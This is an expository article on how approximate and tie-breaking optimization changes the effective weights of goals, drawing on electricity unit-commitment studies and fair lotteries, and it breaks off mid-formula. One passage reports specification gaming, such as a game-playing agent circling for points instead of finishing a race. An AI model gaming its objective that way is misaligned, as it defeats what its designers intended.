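# How approximate optimization changes the weights in an objective

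## Objectives, weights and approximate solutions

Mathematical optimization means choosing the possible decision that does best on some numerical measure. Firms and governments use it to route vehicles, plan staffing and divide budgets, and engineers use it to train machine learning models. Most practical problems involve several goals, so someone has to state how much each should count, usually by giving it a numerical weight. A computer then looks for the decision with the highest weighted total. In large problems it often misses the best one, because the search stops early, works on an easier version of the problem, or covers only some of the possibilities. The decision it returns may come close to the best weighted total but still favour one goal over another in a way the weights did not specify.

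### The parts of a weighted problem

In *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023) divide an optimization problem into decision variables (what the decision-maker can set), an objective (the quantity to maximize or minimize) and constraints (conditions that rule options out). The objective, its weights, the constraints and any written rules make up the specification. The optimizer is the procedure that searches for a good option, such as a commercial solver, a planner, a training algorithm or a method of sampling text from a language model.

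A weighted objective adds up the scores of an option s on the separate goals, each multiplied by its weight:

U(s) = w₁u₁(s) + w₂u₂(s) + … + wₘuₘ(s)

The weights are usually positive and sum to 1. Suppose a system answers questions about customer records, and its developers score each possible way of answering from 0 to 1 on helpfulness and on privacy, with a weight of 0.5 on each. Option A scores 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.3 on privacy, for a total of 0.6. Option B scores 0.7 on both, for a total of 0.7, so it is the better option under the developers' own objective.

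Some large systems use formulas of this kind. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* describes the formula Twitter published for ranking its feed. Learned models predict how likely a user is to take each of several actions on a tweet. The program multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results, and tweets with higher sums appear higher in the feed.

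Unlike a weight, a constraint gives no reason to prefer one permitted option to another, as Laufer and colleagues point out. A developer who maximizes profit but must include a minimum number of rent-stabilized flats will tend to include exactly that number. A constraint therefore behaves like an overwhelming weight up to its threshold and like no weight beyond it. The same two values, access to transport and care with money, can lead to very different bus networks depending on whether a city maximizes access within a budget or lets a company maximize profit while providing a minimum level of access.

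Some options are poor choices whatever the weights. An option is Pareto-optimal if no other option is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one, and the Pareto frontier is the set of all such options. Hutter (2019), in *Fairness without Regret*, notes that the best option under any set of strictly positive weights always lies on this frontier. But when there are finitely many options, an option on the frontier may not be best under any weights. In his example, each applicant to a university has an IQ and a grade. Suppose there is one place and three of these applicants: Amy (IQ 100, grade 10), Isa (110, 9) and Zac (140, 8). All three are on the frontier, because any applicant with a higher IQ than another has a lower grade. If IQ is divided by 10 and given weight θ, and the grade has weight 1 − θ, Amy scores 10, Isa 9 + 2θ and Zac 8 + 6θ. Isa beats Amy only if θ is above 1/2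 and beats Zac only if θ is below 1/4, so no weights select her.

### Weights as exchange rates

In a weighted sum, the ratio of two weights sets how much gain on one objective makes up for a loss on another. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) calls this a value trade-off. A weight therefore has a narrower meaning than the importance of a goal. With weights of 0.5 and 0.5, a one-point gain in helpfulness makes up for a one-point loss in privacy.

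A weight, like any exchange rate, depends on the units. In Hutter's example, a university divides IQ by 10, weights it equally with the grade, and admits the two highest scorers out of six, Bob (IQ 150, grade 7) and Zac. Hutter considers it equally justified to divide IQ by 20, which would bring it into the same 0 to 10 range as the grades. With the weights still equal, Amy would then take Bob's place.

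The range of the available options matters in the same way. Analysts often stretch each score so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1. To keep the original exchange rate, they must multiply each weight by its score's original range. Between A and B, helpfulness varies by 0.2 and privacy by 0.4, so equal weights on the original scores correspond to weights in the ratio 1 to 2 on the stretched ones. An analyst who stretches the scores but leaves the weights at 0.5 and 0.5 changes the objective. A becomes (1, 0), B becomes (0, 1), and B's clear win becomes a tie, even without any error in the search.

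British government guidance warns against this mistake. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) rejects weights based on a criterion's name and recommends "swing weighting", in which people judge how much the step from worst to best on each criterion matters. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024) describes a family choosing a car. Safety is very important to them, but if all the cars on the list are about equally safe, it should get a low weight. People do not make this adjustment unprompted. In the experiments of *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, when participants weighted attributes directly by importance, their weights did not change with the range of outcomes.

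Twitter's weights make sense only alongside the ranges of the probabilities they multiply. Twitter first set the weights so that each weighted probability would contribute a nearly equal amount on average, according to company documentation quoted on the website *Engagement Weight Calculator*. This gives rare actions large weights. The weight for reports multiplies the predicted probability that a particular viewer will report the post, which is usually tiny, and not a count of reports. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a 2026 blog post on the platform's ranking, explains that readers of the code were therefore wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes.

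Even when goals have comparable units and ranges, a goal's influence on the outcome can differ widely from its weight. In *Ratings and rankings*, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) studied indices that combine several indicators into one score. They imagine a dean who rates staff by the unweighted average of publications, teaching and administration, after standardizing all three to the same spread. Teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with publications. The squared correlation with the final rating is then 0.657 for teaching and 0.227 for publications, so by this measure teaching has almost three times the influence at the same weight.

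Real indices show similar gaps. Paruolo and colleagues measured an indicator's importance by the fraction of an index's variance that would disappear, on average, if that indicator were held fixed. In the 2009 Human Development Index, school enrolment had a weight of 1/9 and income a weight of 1/3, but fixing either would have removed about 80 percent of the variance, because the indicators correlate so strongly that each ranks the countries in much the same order. In the Sustainable Society Index, two groups of indicators each had a weight of 2/7, but fixing one would have removed about two thirds of the variance and fixing the other less than a tenth. When the researchers looked for positive weights that would produce the importance the developers had declared, they found that none existed for four of the five indices they tried.

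All of these indices are exact weighted averages, computed without any search. If a goal with half the weight seems to make little difference to the results, that alone is not evidence that the optimizer is at fault.

### Stated and effective weights

A more useful comparison starts from the option the system delivers. Suppose it delivers A although the weights are 0.5 and 0.5. Let w be the weight on helpfulness and 1 − w the weight on privacy. A then scores 0.3 + 0.6w, while B scores 0.7 for every w because its two scores are equal. A scores higher only if w is greater than 2/3, and the two tie at exactly 2/3. Choosing A over B gives up 0.4 of privacy for 0.2 of helpfulness, which makes sense only for someone who values a point of helpfulness more than twice as much as a point of privacy.

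The effective weights of a result are the weights under which it would have been the best available choice. Here the stated weight on helpfulness is 0.5 and the effective weight is somewhere above 2/3. A single decision yields only a range like this, which many decisions taken together can narrow. (Psychometricians use "effective weight" for something else, the share of an index's variance that they attribute to one component through its covariance with the total.)

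Now add option C, which scores 0.6 on helpfulness and 0.2 on privacy. A and B each beat it on both goals, so no positive weights justify it, and a system that delivers it wastes 0.3 points of value at the stated weights. C's lower score on privacy does not show that it neglects privacy in favour of helpfulness. An applicant like Isa is an intermediate case. Nobody beats her on both counts, so choosing her is not a plain waste, but her selection has no effective weights either.

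The size of the loss does not determine the size of the reweighting. Delivering A loses only 0.1 but implies that the weight on helpfulness has shifted from 0.5 to more than 2/3. In a worked example from *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, the leading option scores 85 points and the runner-up 78.5, and raising one criterion's weight from 50 to 60 percent, at the expense of two others, puts the runner-up first. When options are this close in value, a small error by the optimizer can look like a change of priorities.

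The word "available" in the definition also matters. If a rule had excluded B, A would have been the best permitted option with weights of 0.5 and 0.5, and delivering it would imply no reweighting.

### Four causes of an unwelcome result

A user who receives A and finds it careless about privacy cannot tell from the answer why it was produced, because at least four explanations fit.

| Cause | How the system comes to deliver A | What an exact search would return |
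|---|---|---|
| Wrong specification | Someone enters weights of 0.7 and 0.3 by mistake; A scores 0.72 and B 0.70 | A |
| Wrong data or estimates | A faulty test puts B's privacy at 0.4, so that B appears to score 0.55 | A |
| Exact optimum of a correct specification | A rule that everyone accepts requires helpfulness of at least 0.8, which excludes B | A |
| Optimizer | The search stops at A before it has examined B | B |

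Better optimization helps only in the last row, so tests to distinguish the causes typically vary the search and hold everything else fixed.

Wrong specifications have received the most attention in machine learning. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the term specification gaming for behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, cite a boat in a racing game that earned the most points by circling in a harbour instead of finishing the race. In such cases the optimizer succeeds on the objective it was given. Rudner and Toner distinguish the ideal specification (what the designers want), the design specification (what they write down) and the revealed specification (what the system does). A gap between the ideal and design specifications is a specification error, while a gap between the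 design and revealed specifications may come from the data or the optimizer. Their scheme does not separate these last two causes, though they note that a system with a well-specified objective can fail for reasons unrelated to specification.

It is not always clear whether a problem lies in the specification or the data. Laufer and colleagues discuss an algorithm that helped allocate health services to 200 million Americans a year. Its developers trained it to predict patients' future costs, not their needs. Because Black patients had historically had less access to care, the algorithm recommended too few of them for help. Laufer and colleagues class this as a measurement problem. One could equally call it a wrong objective, since the target itself was not what anyone cared about. Either way, fitting costs more exactly would have left the bias in place.

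Errors in estimates can even make exact optimization harmful. Harry Markowitz's method computes the best investment portfolio from estimates of each asset's return and risk. Laufer and colleagues recount that practitioners found it did worse than human judgement, and worse even than holding equal amounts of every asset. The assets with the highest estimated returns tended to have the largest measurement errors, so the method allocated too much money to them.

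The remaining possibility is that nothing has failed. Hutter's university, with its first scaling, admits two men from a pool in which men and women have the same average IQ and grades. Hutter calls this arguably unfair, and a rule requiring at least 30 percent women would lower the total score from 22 to 21. A better search would not change the outcome, so critics have to argue for a different objective or an added constraint. If on reflection they want neither, they dislike a consequence of something they have chosen. Laufer and colleagues also warn against the opposite error of treating a decision as ethically justified because it is optimal. One can make almost any decision optimal by restricting the options and framing the objective suitably.

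### Arbitrary and systematic error

Even when the optimizer is at fault, its errors may not consistently shift the balance between goals. Suppose there is also an option D that reverses A's scores, with 0.3 on helpfulness and 0.9 on privacy, for a total of 0.6 at equal weights. Over 100 similar decisions, one optimizer returns B in 80, A in 10 and D in 10, while another returns B in 80 and A in 20. Both average a total of 0.68 out of a possible 0.70. The first averages 0.68 on each goal, while the second averages 0.74 on helpfulness and 0.62 on privacy.

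The first optimizer's error is arbitrary. It causes some loss and may harm the person who happens to get A or D, but nobody could predict which goal would lose. The second optimizer's error is systematic. It goes in the same direction each time, and someone who understood the procedure could in principle have predicted that direction. The prediction would need a mechanism, such as a search that always examines helpful answers first, or one that can assess helpfulness quickly but privacy only slowly. Only systematic error amounts to a change in the weights in any sense that matters for policy. The average loss is 0.02 in both cases, so it cannot be used to tell them apart.

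Laufer and colleagues similarly distinguish imprecise measurements, which scatter at random, from biased ones, which err consistently. The portfolio example shows that random errors in an optimizer's inputs become systematic errors in its output when it selects the highest estimates, because the options with the noisiest scores have the best chance of ranking highest by luck.

### Why approximation is normal, and what it assumes

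Many everyday optimization problems, such as vehicle routing, timetabling and choosing projects under a budget, are NP-hard. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A polynomial-time algorithm for any of these problems would yield one for every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and whether one exists is the open question known as P versus NP. A problem can have a huge number of options and still be easy. There are more than 10²⁰ ways to admit 20 students out of 100, but if the value of a class is the sum of its members' scores, sorting the applicants by score solves the problem. Problems are usually hard because choices interact, as when the best next stop for a van depends on all its other stops. NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, however, and good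 solvers find exact solutions to many large practical problems. People accept approximate solutions for the rest, and whenever they need an answer within seconds.

Laufer and colleagues examine two ways of getting an approximate solution. A relaxation replaces the problem with an easier one. In their formal definition, the relaxed version of a minimization problem allows every option the original did, and possibly more, and gives none of the original options a higher value than before. An approximation algorithm runs in polynomial time and guarantees a solution whose value is within a stated factor of the best. In their view, both methods involve value judgements, even where the modellers see only technique. The modellers have decided that a nearly optimal result is acceptable as a decision and that the gain in speed justifies the loss in performance. They may also have left out a real feature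 of the situation because it would have made the objective too hard to compute. These choices affect the decision whether or not the modellers thought about them.

Laufer and colleagues criticize practice more than research, which they say tends to characterize its approximations precisely. They see the danger in private settings that prioritize fast product development. Teams there may call the solution of a relaxed problem "optimal" without qualification, omit the guarantee, or apply an algorithm to a class of problems for which nobody has proved it works. These complaints are plausible, but Laufer and colleagues support them only by argument. They offer no documented case of harm from relaxation or approximation, as they do for the health algorithm and the portfolios.

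Their remedy, reporting the guarantee, is also incomplete. Suppose an algorithm promises at least 85 percent of the best possible total. This rules out C, which reaches 57 percent of B's total, but allows both A, which reaches 86 percent, and D. The percentage also depends on where the scale starts. Adding 1 to every option's total changes no comparison between them, but it raises A to 94 percent. The Government Analysis Function makes the same point about benefit scores in general, whose differences are meaningful but whose ratios are not. A user who knows the guarantee knows how much of the total may be missing, but not whether the loss will be in helpfulness or privacy.

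## Stopping within a tolerance of the optimum

As they run, solvers for problems with yes-or-no decisions usually calculate how far their solution's total could be from the best possible total, and they stop once that gap falls below a tolerance. A goal that contributes less than the tolerance to the total can lose all its influence on the solution.

### Branch and bound

Suppose a delivery firm must decide which depots to open to serve its customers at the lowest cost. The standard method, branch and bound, begins by solving a relaxation in which depots can be partly open. Since the relaxation keeps all the original options, its lowest cost is a lower bound on the true minimum. The solver then picks a depot and splits the problem into two branches, one with the depot open and one with it closed. It solves the relaxation again in each branch and continues splitting. Some branches yield a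 solution with no partly open depots, and the solver keeps the cheapest of these. It discards any branch whose lower bound is above the cost of that solution, because nothing in the branch can be better.

At any moment the true minimum lies between the lowest bound among the remaining branches and the cost of the best solution so far. The relative optimality gap is

(cost of best solution − lower bound) / cost of best solution

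The solver stops when the optimality gap falls to the tolerance or when time runs out. HiGHS, an open-source solver, has a default tolerance of 0.0001, or 0.01 percent. *Do Centrally Committed Electricity Markets Provide Useful Price Signals?* (Sioshansi and Tignor, 2012) gives the same default for the commercial solver CPLEX. Electricity markets often use schedules with gaps of 0.1 or 0.001 percent, according to *Near-Optimal Solutions for Day-Ahead Unit Commitment* (2024).

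The calculated gap is the most a solution can be above the optimum. The true gap may be smaller, because the lower bound used in the calculation may be below the optimum. In a large test in *Pricing in Day-Ahead Electricity Markets with Near-Optimal Unit Commitment* (Eldridge, O'Neill and Hobbs, 2018), the first complete solution had a calculated gap of 0.023 percent but was 0.018 percent above the optimum.

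### Terms smaller than the tolerance

Suppose the delivery firm adds a welfare term to its objective that penalizes night shifts by between 0 and 8,000. The total is about 10 million, so a tolerance of 0.1 percent allows an error of 10,000. The two leading schedules are as follows.

| Schedule | Operating cost | Night-shift penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9,992,000 | 8,000 | 10,000,000 |
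| Q | 9,992,500 | 0 | 9,992,500 |

Q is the best schedule. P has the worst possible score on night shifts, but its total is only 0.075 percent higher than Q's. If the solver finds P first and has a lower bound of at least 9,990,000, it stops and reports success. Choosing P over Q saves 500 in operating costs but adds 8,000 in night-shift penalties, which makes sense only if night shifts get at most one sixteenth of their stated weight.

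The same can happen with any sufficiently small term. Let the total be T(x) = C(x) + W(x), where W already includes its weight and lies between 0 and R. Let x* be the solution that minimizes the total, and let x₀ be the one that minimizes C while ignoring W. Then

T(x₀) = C(x₀) + W(x₀) ≤ C(x*) + R ≤ T(x*) + R

Ignoring the term therefore worsens the objective by at most R. If R is smaller than the tolerance times the total, x₀ is an acceptable solution even when W takes its worst value. A larger term is partly protected. In this problem, a term worth up to 80,000 could lose at most an eighth of its range, provided the other terms are already at their best values.

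The tolerance allows the solver to neglect the small term but does not make it do so, since the solver might equally have found Q first. The solver also includes the term in every relaxation it solves, so once it has fixed the yes-or-no decisions, it usually takes the term into account when setting the remaining quantities. Terms that depend on the yes-or-no decisions are more likely to be neglected. Solvers commonly branch first on the decisions that move the lower bound most, so they may stop before they reach the decisions that move it least. That would make the neglect systematic, though whether it happens depends on the solver and the problem.

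The tolerance in money also grows with the total value of the objective. If the 10 million problem had ten welfare terms of 8,000 each, the solver could leave any one of them at its worst value, but not all ten, because together they exceed the tolerance. If the firm instead merges ten regions into a single problem, each with its own welfare term, the total rises to 100 million and the tolerance to 100,000, so all ten terms could be at their worst at once. The firm can check for this before running the solver by comparing each term's range with the tolerance in money. At the HiGHS default, the tolerance for the 10 million problem would be 1,000, and the solver could not stop at P.

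### Ranked objectives

Another way to protect a small goal is to rank the objectives instead of adding them up. The solver optimizes the highest-ranked objective first. It then optimizes the next one while keeping the first at or near the value it reached, and so on. HiGHS and the commercial solver Gurobi offer this option. The solver would then optimize night shifts in a separate pass, where a tolerance of 0.1 percent is at most 8 instead of 10,000.

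Ranking objectives also causes problems with tolerances. If the first pass finds P's operating cost of 9,992,000 and the second must not exceed it, the second pass cannot choose Q, and the night shifts stay. Modellers can avoid this by letting the first objective get slightly worse. An allowance of 0.1 percent raises the limit to about 10,002,000, which admits Q. But the second pass ignores operating cost below that limit, so it could also return a schedule that costs 9,000 more than Q and is no better on night shifts.

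The losses can add up. Gurobi's *Additional Details*, a page of the solver's documentation, warns that the solver may not solve each pass to exact optimality. If the first pass stops 0.1 percent above the minimum and the second uses up a further allowance of 0.1 percent, operating cost ends up about 20,000 above its minimum. Every objective except the last can lose value twice, once when its own pass stops early and again when later passes use its allowance. Gurobi also has an optional setting that simplifies the problem more aggressively at the start, which can speed up the search but may slightly worsen the lower-ranked objectives.

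### Unit commitment

The effects of stopping early are best documented in electricity markets. In much of the United States, an independent system operator runs an auction for the next day's power. The owners of generating units submit their costs for starting up, staying on and producing each megawatt-hour (MWh), along with technical limits. The operator decides which units to run in each hour and how much each should produce to meet demand at the lowest total cost. This problem, called unit commitment, is hard because many units have a minimum output, must stay on for several hours once started, and can change their output only gradually. Operators have a few hours to produce a schedule. The test by Eldridge and colleagues, based on the PJM market in the eastern United States, has 1,011 units and more than 72,000 yes-or-no variables.

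Sioshansi and Tignor point out that when a monopoly owned all the units, a slightly suboptimal schedule raised its costs only a little. In a market, the schedule also determines who earns money. All units selling at the same place in a given hour receive the same price, normally the cost of supplying one more MWh with the units that are on. If a unit's revenue for the day does not cover the costs in its offer, the operator adds a make-whole payment. A unit's surplus is its revenue minus those costs.

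The objective counts a dollar of cost equally whoever incurs it and gives no weight to anyone's surplus, so a change in surplus is a side effect of the schedule and does not by itself show that the effective weights have changed. Small units, however, can be neglected in the same way as small terms in the objective. Eldridge and colleagues warn that an operator may leave a unit off because its benefit to the system is smaller than the optimality gap. MISO, the operator for much of the Midwest, used a tolerance of 0.1 percent, which would be about $29,500 on the $29.5 million daily cost of Eldridge and colleagues' test system. They also mention real disputes over low-cost renewable plants that the software did not select, although they should have been profitable to run. The average generating unit is getting smaller, according to *A Fast Relax-and-Round Approach to Unit Commitment* (2026),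 so the benefits of more units may fall within a fixed percentage tolerance in future.

### Lagrangian relaxation

Branch and bound was once too slow for markets with hundreds of units, so operators used Lagrangian relaxation instead. This method removes the requirement that supply equal demand, which ties all the units together, and puts a price on power in each hour. The algorithm finds each unit's most profitable schedule separately at those prices, then raises prices in hours when supply falls short, lowers them in hours when there is too much, and repeats. Any set of prices also yields a lower bound on the true minimum cost. *An Application of Lagrangian Relaxation to Scheduling in Power-Generation Systems* (Muckstadt and Koenig, 1977) used such bounds within branch and bound.

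The units' separate plans rarely add up to demand exactly. A small rise in price can make several similar units start at once, turning a shortage into an excess. A heuristic must then switch units on or off until the schedule is feasible, so the final choice of units depends partly on the heuristic. *Optimal Short-Term Scheduling of Large-Scale Power Systems* (1983) found that the gap between the bound and the best schedule shrinks relative to total cost as the number of units grows. The gap can still be large compared with what a single unit contributes.

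Johnson, Oren and Svoboda (1997), in *Equity and Efficiency of Unit Commitment in Competitive Electricity Markets*, first drew attention to the consequences for owners. They studied 17 units over a week, using data from the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric. Because cost is nearly flat around the optimum, Lagrangian relaxation can produce many different schedules with almost the same total cost. These schedules led to different prices, so the units' combined profits varied by up to 6 percent between them, according to a passage from the paper reproduced in *Revisiting MIP Gaps and Pricing in RTO-scale Unit Commitment* (Eldridge and O'Neill, 2018). Johnson and colleagues regarded the schedules as equally efficient but not equally fair. They also worried that owners who understood this would misstate their costs to influence the outcome.

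### Eleven schedules for New England

Sioshansi, O'Neill and Oren (2008), in *Economic Consequences of Alternative Solution Methods for Centralized Unit Commitment*, repeated the analysis on a realistic scale, using one day's offers from 276 units in the New England market. They simplified the problem enough to find the true optimum, then ran Lagrangian relaxation with different settings for how quickly the price adjustments shrink. The eleven resulting schedules cost between 0.53 and 1.82 percent more than the optimum.

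In each of the eleven schedules, between 109 and 141 units earned a different surplus than they would have at the optimum, before any make-whole payments. Some units ran when they should have been off, and others had the right schedule but received the wrong price. One unit would have lost $2,387 at the optimum but usually made a small gain in the eleven schedules, mainly because it sold much of its output in one evening hour when the price was more than $45 per MWh too high in all eleven.

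Prices can move this much because they depend on which unit would supply the next MWh. Replacing one such unit with another may add only a few dollars to the total cost, but the new price applies to all the power sold in that hour. If demand is 10,000 MWh and the price rises by $5, consumers pay $50,000 more. In the PJM-based test, Eldridge and colleagues collected 100 schedules within 0.1 percent of the optimum. The schedules' costs differed by at most $28,324, but what consumers paid for energy ranged from $48.2 million to $55.9 million.

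Make-whole payments reduced the differences in New England but did not remove them. A unit that barely covers its costs ends the day with zero surplus whether it stays off or runs at a loss and receives compensation. However, units that earned far too much kept the money. With the payments, the average change in surplus across the eleven schedules was between $845 and $1,225 per unit, and the largest change was between $23,556 and $33,641.

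### Stopping branch and bound early

By the time of that study, faster computers and better algorithms had made branch and bound practical for real markets, and several operators had adopted it or planned to. It usually leaves a smaller gap than Lagrangian relaxation. Eldridge and O'Neill cite an estimate that PJM's switch saved $90 million a year in production costs. Sioshansi and colleagues asked whether branch and bound would also solve the fairness problem.

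On the simplified model, the solver found five complete schedules on the way to the optimum, all within 0.005 percent of it. With make-whole payments, four of them gave every unit the same surplus as the optimum, and the fifth gave surpluses that differed by at most $0.02 per MWh.

The researchers then used New England's complete model, which also includes demand bids, several types of reserve and the transmission network. This time the solver passed through 38 schedules before reaching the optimum. The table below lists five of them, with the average difference between units' surplus under each schedule and under the optimum, after make-whole payments.

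| Schedule | Gap from optimum | Average difference in surplus ($ per MWh) |
|---|---|---|
| 6th | 0.33% | 0.76 |
| 17th | 0.13% | 0.04 |
| 20th | 0.06% | 0.20 |
| 34th | 0.001% | 0.26 |
| 38th | less than 0.000001% | 0.01 |

The 34th schedule is more than a hundred times closer to the optimum than the 17th, but its average difference in surplus is over six times as large. Even the 38th, whose total value is nine cents below the optimum, has a price that is 1.43 percent too high in at least one hour. Sioshansi and colleagues conclude that a smaller gap does not guarantee smaller differences in payoffs, and that only an exact solution removes the problem.

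Their figures also support the milder conclusion that tightening the tolerance helped overall, although an operator could not rely on any particular reduction to help. In the twelve schedules with gaps above 0.3 percent, the average difference was between $0.44 and $0.76, while in the other 26 it never exceeded $0.27.

### Whether the same units lose each time

Differences on a single day might cancel out over a year. To find out, Sioshansi and Tignor simulated the New England market day by day with 2005 demand. They ran the year four times, with tolerances of 1 percent, 0.01 percent, 0.0001 percent and zero.

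The differences did not cancel out. Compared with the exact solution, some units lost their entire annual surplus, while others more than tripled theirs. One unit earned $8.1 million in the exact run, $7.3 million at a tolerance of 1 percent and $13.9 million at 0.01 percent. Another lost $234,000 on one September day, mostly because the price in a single hour was $60 per MWh instead of $502. Sioshansi and Tignor attribute the lasting differences partly to persistence, since a unit that is on today is more likely to be on tomorrow.

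Across the four runs, surplus varied more for units that can start for short periods, change output quickly and run at low levels. Peaking plants, which run only when demand is very high, typically have these features. On a hot day, the operator may have to choose between running a peaking plant for an hour or two and starting a slower plant earlier. The two options may cost nearly the same, but a peaking plant that runs only a few hours a year can earn much of its annual surplus on such a day. Congestion costs also varied about three times as much in Connecticut, where transmission limits often restrict imports, as in the other zones.

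*Near-Optimal Solutions for Day-Ahead Unit Commitment* describes the choice among near-optimal schedules as random, but Eldridge and O'Neill argue that because the algorithm is deterministic, the same transfers are likely to recur on days with similar conditions. The two positions are partly compatible. A deterministic algorithm repeats its choice when the inputs are identical, but a slight change in one offer can produce a different schedule, and it may be impossible to predict whom the change will favour.

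The finding about peaking plants concerns how much their surplus varies, and does not show that they lose on average. Of the 13 units with large differences that Sioshansi and Tignor list, eight earned either more than in the exact run at all three looser tolerances or less at all three. This is weak evidence of a consistent direction, because if the four runs were interchangeable, the exact run would give a unit its highest or lowest surplus half the time, and we would expect six or seven such units by chance.

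The evidence on what consumers pay is also mixed. In all eleven of the New England schedules from Lagrangian relaxation, consumers paid 1.6 to 2.5 percent more than at the optimum. But those schedules came from one algorithm on one day and had identical prices in 22 of the 24 hours, so they are little more than a single observation. In the 100 schedules for the PJM-based system, energy payments averaged $53.0 million, close to the $53.2 million at the optimum. Those schedules are not a representative sample either, because the solver found most of them by continuing to search near the optimum.

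The studies therefore support a systematic difference in risk but not in average earnings. The difference in risk can still have a lasting effect. Sioshansi and Tignor suggest that uncertain income may discourage investment in flexible plants, which power systems need more as they add wind and solar.

### Pricing rules that limit the redistribution

Sioshansi and Tignor suggested that markets might leave the decision to start a unit to its owner. Eldridge, O'Neill and Hobbs, in *Near-Optimal Scheduling in Day-Ahead Markets*, propose keeping the central schedule and changing how the operator calculates prices from it. They compare four rules:

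- The restricted rule, which is the standard one, fixes each unit as on or off according to the schedule.
- The partial rule allows units that are on to count as partly on, so that prices can reflect their fixed costs, but keeps the other units off.
- The tight and loose rules allow every unit to count as partly on, whatever the schedule. The tight rule adds constraints that bring this relaxation closer to the real problem.

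The tight and loose rules approximate convex hull pricing, which uses the prices that give the highest lower bound in Lagrangian relaxation. Because these prices do not depend on which schedule the operator selects, Eldridge and colleagues can prove a limit on how much payments differ between schedules.

At given prices, there is a maximum that each unit could earn if it chose its own schedule. The operator's schedule may give it less, and the shortfall is its lost opportunity cost. If prices stay the same, the maximum does too, so a change of schedule can affect a unit's profit only by changing its shortfall or the compensation it receives for it. Let z be the cost of the schedule in use, z* the minimum cost, and L the lower bound that the prices imply. Leaving aside a small correction for network limits, the shortfalls of all units add up to z − L in the schedule in use and to z* − L at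 the optimum. The changes in the units' profits therefore cannot total more than the sum of these two amounts. The same limit applies to the change in what consumers pay. Adding the two limits gives

redistribution ≤ 2(z − z*) + 4(z* − L)

where redistribution means the sum of all gains and losses, ignoring their signs. The first part is small when the schedule is nearly optimal, and the second when the relaxation is tight. Convex hull prices make L as large as possible and so give the lowest limit. Under the restricted and partial rules a change of schedule can change the prices, and with them every unit's maximum. Eldridge and colleagues found no comparable limit for those rules.

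They illustrate this with a market that needs slightly more than 225 MWh. Five units can each produce up to 25 MWh at $10 per MWh, five can each produce either exactly 25 MWh at $15 per MWh or nothing, and five can each produce up to 25 MWh at $25 per MWh. The cheapest schedule uses all of the $10 units, four of the $15 units and a small amount from a $25 unit. Under the restricted rule, the $25 unit sets the price. Each $15 unit that runs makes a profit of $250 and the one left out makes nothing, even though leaving out any of the five would give the same total cost. Under the tight rule, the price is $15, and none of the five makes a profit whether or not it runs.

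Eldridge and colleagues then tested the rules on two sets of larger cases, using schedules within 0.1 percent of the best one found. The smaller system had 96 units, and the PJM-based systems had about 1,000. The table gives the average redistribution as a percentage of system cost.

| Pricing rule | 96-unit cases | PJM-based cases |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | 10.1 | 0.80 |
| Partial | 25.1 | 0.48 |
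| Tight | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Loose | 2.28 | 0.02 |

The tight rule did best in both sets, and its redistribution was at most about a tenth of the proven limit. The loose rule did much worse in the 96-unit cases, where its relaxation was about 30 percent below the cost of the schedules, compared with 0.28 percent for the tight rule. The partial rule has no proven limit on redistribution. MISO's pricing method resembles the partial rule because it lets units that are off affect prices only in narrow circumstances.

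Exact convex hull prices are harder to compute than these approximations, though *Computation of Convex Hull Prices* (2020) presents an exact method and tests it on realistic data from a system operator. A market that adopts the tight rule makes payments less sensitive to the solver, but also changes how it shares the gains from trade. In the 15-unit example, the tight rule reduces what consumers pay for energy from $5,625 to $3,375 and the profit of each $10 unit from $375 to $125.

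The remedy works because an electricity market calculates payments in a separate step after it has chosen the schedule. The delivery firm has no such step for its night shifts. If the solver stops at schedule P, the drivers work the shifts in it. The firm can prevent this only by changing the tolerance, the ranking or the objective.

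## Choosing among equally good solutions

Solving a problem exactly removes the errors that come from stopping early, but when several solutions tie for the best total, details of the solver still determine who benefits. In the 15-unit electricity market above, for example, leaving out any one of the five $15 units gave the same total cost.

### Three people and one pair

Suppose A can pair with B, and B can pair with C, but A and C cannot pair. A program maximizes the number of people paired and counts everyone equally. The highest possible total is 2, and both A–B and B–C reach it. Most solvers are deterministic, so if one returns A–B, it will return A–B every time the same problem recurs, and C will never be paired.

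The effective weights do not show this. A–B is the best choice under any weights that count A at least as much as C, including the stated weights. Even a hundred such decisions would fit equal weights and a preference for A equally well. The difference appears only in the chances of selection, which are 100 percent for A and zero for C.

A lottery that picks each pairing half the time gives A and C a 50 percent chance each. B is in both pairings, so it is still certain of a place. The total is 2 either way, so the lottery doesn't change the value of the objective, although A is no longer certain of a place.

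Hojny, Spieksma and Wessel (2023), in *Fairness in Graph-Theoretical Optimization Problems*, note that a choice among equally good solutions is hard to explain to the person who loses. They also mention auctions in which two allocations tie for the highest value but a bidder wins something in only one of them. Such ties have led to legal disputes.

### Equal chances for people

*Fair integer programming under dichotomous and cardinal preferences* (Demeulemeester, Goossens and colleagues, 2023) describes a school with three places left and five applicants, two of whom are twins who will only come together. The school can fill its places with the twins and any one of the others, or with the three non-twins. With default settings, the commercial solvers Gurobi and CPLEX always choose the three non-twins, even if the user enters the applicants in a different order.

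Drawing one of the four solutions with equal probability would favour the twins instead. They appear in three of the four, so they would have a 75 percent chance and each other applicant 50 percent. To give everyone 60 percent, the lottery must pick the solution with the three single applicants 40 percent of the time and each of the other three 20 percent of the time.

It is not always possible to give everyone an equal chance of being chosen. In another of their examples, the optimal solutions are to choose person 1 alone, persons 2 and 3, or persons 2 and 4. Person 2's chance is always the sum of the chances of persons 3 and 4. A common alternative is the leximin rule, which makes the lowest chance as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. Here it picks each solution a third of the time, so person 2 has a chance of two thirds and everyone else has a chance of one third.

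### Computing the lottery

If a program can list all the optimal solutions, it can find the lottery with the highest minimum chance by solving a linear program, which Hojny and colleagues set out. Let pₛ be the probability of picking solution s:

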